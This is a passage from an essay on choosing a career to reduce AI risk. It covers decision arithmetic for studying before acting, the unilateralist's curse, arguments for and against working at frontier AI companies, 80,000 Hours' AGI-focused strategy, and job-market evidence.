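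0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 8 = 4.8 − 0.64 = 4.16.

The action may also achieve less after a year's wait. The study is worth doing only if the delay reduces the action's value by less than 1 − 2.8/4.16, or about 33%.

At 60% accuracy, the study is worth nothing. If the result is unfavorable, the probability that the action is good falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Acting then still has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1, so she would act whatever the result. The study could change her decision only if it were right more than about 65% of the time.

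A year of study may well be enough for her to judge with that accuracy whether she would make a good policy adviser. It seems less likely to be enough for judging whether faster AI progress is safer, since people who had studied that question for years still disagreed. She should therefore spend most of her study time on questions that a year can help answer.

Sometimes she can learn by taking the job. Suppose the same gain or loss is spread evenly over ten years, and a year in the job would teach her as much as a year of study. Studying first leaves nine years, worth 0.9 × 4.16 = 3.74. Starting at once adds the first year's expected 0.28, for a total of 4.02, provided she leaves if the evidence turns against the job. If the chance that she would stay despite that evidence, because of the salary or her friends there, is more than about 23%, she does better to study first.

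### When many people can act alone

In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, a danger that arises when several well-meaning people can each take the same action and any one of them can cause its effects alone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

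Some people overrate an action and others underrate it, but if any one of them can take it alone, whether it happens depends on the person who overrates it most. Suppose an action is harmful and each person has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it good. If only one person can act, the chance that it happens is 10%. With five people it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%, even though everyone's judgment is equally good. If the action instead needed a majority vote of ten people, the chance would be about one in 7,000.

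Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should lean towards conforming with the group. They can share and discuss their evidence. Someone who can't do that can allow for the possibility that she may be the most optimistic person who considered the action, or she can follow the decision the group would reach by a fair procedure. If an action needs everyone's cooperation, so that any one person can block it, the curse works the other way and the group does too little.

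When other people decide against an action, their decision is evidence that it may be a bad one. Suppose the person in our example learns that someone equally well informed, who judges such questions correctly 70% of the time, considered the same action and declined. If his errors are independent of hers, the probability that the action is good falls from 60% to 39%, and its expected value falls from +2.8 to about −1. But if they both relied on the same article, his decision is much weaker evidence.

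She should therefore be most willing to defer to others with similar aims when they could have taken the same action but didn't, and when the action is hard to undo and affects many people. Publishing a dangerous test method and founding another leading AI company are both examples. She has less reason to defer when the others would lose money if she acted, or when she knows something they don't. Even then, she should usually share what she knows with someone independent before acting. Applying for an ordinary job seldom raises this problem, because an employer has to agree and the effect is usually small.

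### The dispute over joining a leading AI company

One person rarely determines what an AI company does, but her work may still do harm. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) calls the decision complicated but favours jobs that directly address a danger, such as alignment research, writing rules for releasing models, or protecting model weights. People in these jobs have better models, more computing power and easier access to decision-makers than they would outside the company. They may reduce the risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

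Most other jobs at such companies mainly speed up AI development or help the company succeed. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid these jobs, including sales and fundraising, unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against joining any leading company, because none has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people and one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. A researcher who finds something important may have signed an agreement that stops her from taking it elsewhere. The companies also spend most of their resources on making models more capable, and nobody knows at what point those models will become catastrophically dangerous.

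80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the reply that a company would just hire somebody else. The person who gets the offer is probably better at the job than the runner-up, so if the work is harmful, they would do more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of able people, so an extra applicant increases the total amount of work done.

Another defence, from one of 80,000 Hours' anonymous advisers, is that about 6,000 authors attended a major AI conference in 2021, so one more person would add only a 6,000th to the effort. But a tiny share of an enormous effect can still be large. If the work of all 6,000 raised the chance of human extinction by six percentage points, one person's share would be a thousandth of a point, or about 80,000 expected deaths in today's population of 8 billion. The same reasoning can make one good safety researcher's contribution enormous,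 so it doesn't show whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

The harder disagreement is whether safety work inside a company reduces the danger more than it helps the company's products succeed. The answer depends largely on how hard alignment is, as in the earlier dispute between insiders and campaigners. Security work is the easiest to defend, because protecting a powerful model is probably useful no matter how responsible its developer is.

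The work may change, so a job title isn't a reliable guide to it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles. The reverse also happens, as when Anthropic moved product engineers to security work.

The job may also change how the employee thinks, because her colleagues believe in what they are doing and part of her pay may depend on the company's success. Until 2024, OpenAI put financial pressure on departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep savings, friends and sources of ideas outside the company, and to be ready to quit. An employee who writes down in advance what would make her leave will find it harder to loosen those conditions later.

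Engineers can also do this work at the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. Governments pay less, so they find it harder to recruit. An engineer who can accept the lower salary might therefore add more in government than at a company with many strong applicants.

80,000 Hours discloses a possible conflict of interest in its advice. Karnofsky, who has close ties to Anthropic, co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The advice may still be right, but it is worth checking whether people without such ties have reached the same conclusion.

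### How good the career advice is

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its reasons were that AGI might arrive soon, that few people were working on the risks, and that laws and norms were still open to influence. It called the change a bet and said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

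Advice that depends on a forecast date can change faster than a person can change careers. The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030, but after January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade". It still considered 2030 plausible, but thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before. Someone who had left a degree in 2025 because of the earlier date would then have lost part of her reason for leaving. Yet in May 2026, Todd reported shorter forecasts from people he trusted, some of whom saw a 10% chance that AI research would be automated that year.

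Some critics thought 80,000 Hours had become too narrow. One complained that it was in effect treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Koehler, replying for the organisation, said organisations have always had to choose some nearer outcome to aim for. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* objected that the organisation had not consulted people publicly, although about 80% of its new material would now concern AGI. The forum user untanglerfish proposed that it commit in advance to reversing the change if, for example, AI investment fell below a set level or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. This would help readers see what evidence the advice depends on. 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong.

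The narrower focus also affects how well a community can diversify its work. If one adviser reaches a large share of the people choosing careers of this kind, they will share its mistakes. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that other problems will now get less attention, and it has invited new organisations to advise on them.

The largest public count of jobs is *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which covers AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. One posting can require several skills.

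| Employer | Posts | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nongovernmental organisations | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

Among leadership posts, 52% called for management skills and under 9% for research skills. These figures can help someone see where her skills might fit, but they don't show which skills are scarce, since an employer may get 300 good applications for a common kind of job and none for a rare one. Organisations also fill many posts, especially senior ones, without advertising them.

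Other evidence suggests that new researchers are plentiful. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to complete one in 2026. The job board listed about 520 posts a year that called for research, so there may be four or five new fellows for each. The ratio could be lower, because one advertisement may cover several jobs and some people complete two fellowships. But organisations struggle to find research managers, senior operations staff and grant assessors. Only a few dozen people worldwide assess grants for AI safety.

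80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) asked 38 leaders how people should improve their skills. They most often named BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but a programme that selects so strictly will admit many people who would have found such work anyway. Measuring its effect would require comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The same problem affects a Hoover Institution speaker biography that credits 80,000 Hours with helping more than 3,000 people find careers tackling the world's most pressing problems. It doesn't show what they would have done otherwise, or whether their work helped.

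Many applicants find the gap between the advice and the job market frustrating. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asks why organisations that call their problems urgent don't hire and train more of the strong candidates who apply. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied that many applicants lack the specific skills or knowledge of the field, and that organisations struggle to absorb more people. Another reader compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers.

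Barnes's explanation fits what MATS heard from employers, but it also supports part of the complaint, because telling a new graduate "we need more people" is misleading if the field mainly needs experienced managers. Some readers also thought employers overvalued experience within the field and so rejected the managers they said they lacked. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone has nothing to contribute. After many rejections, though, a candidate should consider the wider job market, where Barnes says there are many useful roles.

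For people who keep their present jobs, Todd suggests donating. His example is METR, which has about 30 promising projects but only enough staff to complete one or two a quarter, so finishing them all would take roughly four to eight years. A donation would speed this up if METR could use it to hire suitable people, so a donor would want to know whether METR mainly lacks money or suitable candidates.

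### Reasons that don't depend on the distant future

An engineer can refuse to hide a dangerous test result because hiding it would be dishonest, whatever the effect on the distant future. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that common-sense morality gives a person a strong reason not to do a harmful job, even if somebody else would do it instead.

Other reasons come from particular people. A nurse can see that her patients need her, and an official has accepted a duty to the public she serves. One reader of Nick's post wanted to change careers but had a demanding job and small children, and a parent can put children first without a theory of the long-run future.

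Such reasons are a clearer guide to which work to refuse than to which work to choose. Honesty rules out the cover-up, but the engineer could still work on security, medicine or video games. In choosing among these jobs, she can reasonably consider whether she would enjoy the work, whom it would help soon, and whether she could explain it openly to the people it affects.

These reasons also matter to people who do trust estimates of long-run benefit. Someone who plans to take a job she considers harmful, hoping to gain influence later, is relying on a long chain of predictions. The harm comes first and is easier to foresee than the benefit. 80,000 Hours is wary of these plans because people can use them to justify unethical acts, though it doesn't say such plans are always wrong. It recommends first looking hard for another way to gain the same skills and connections.
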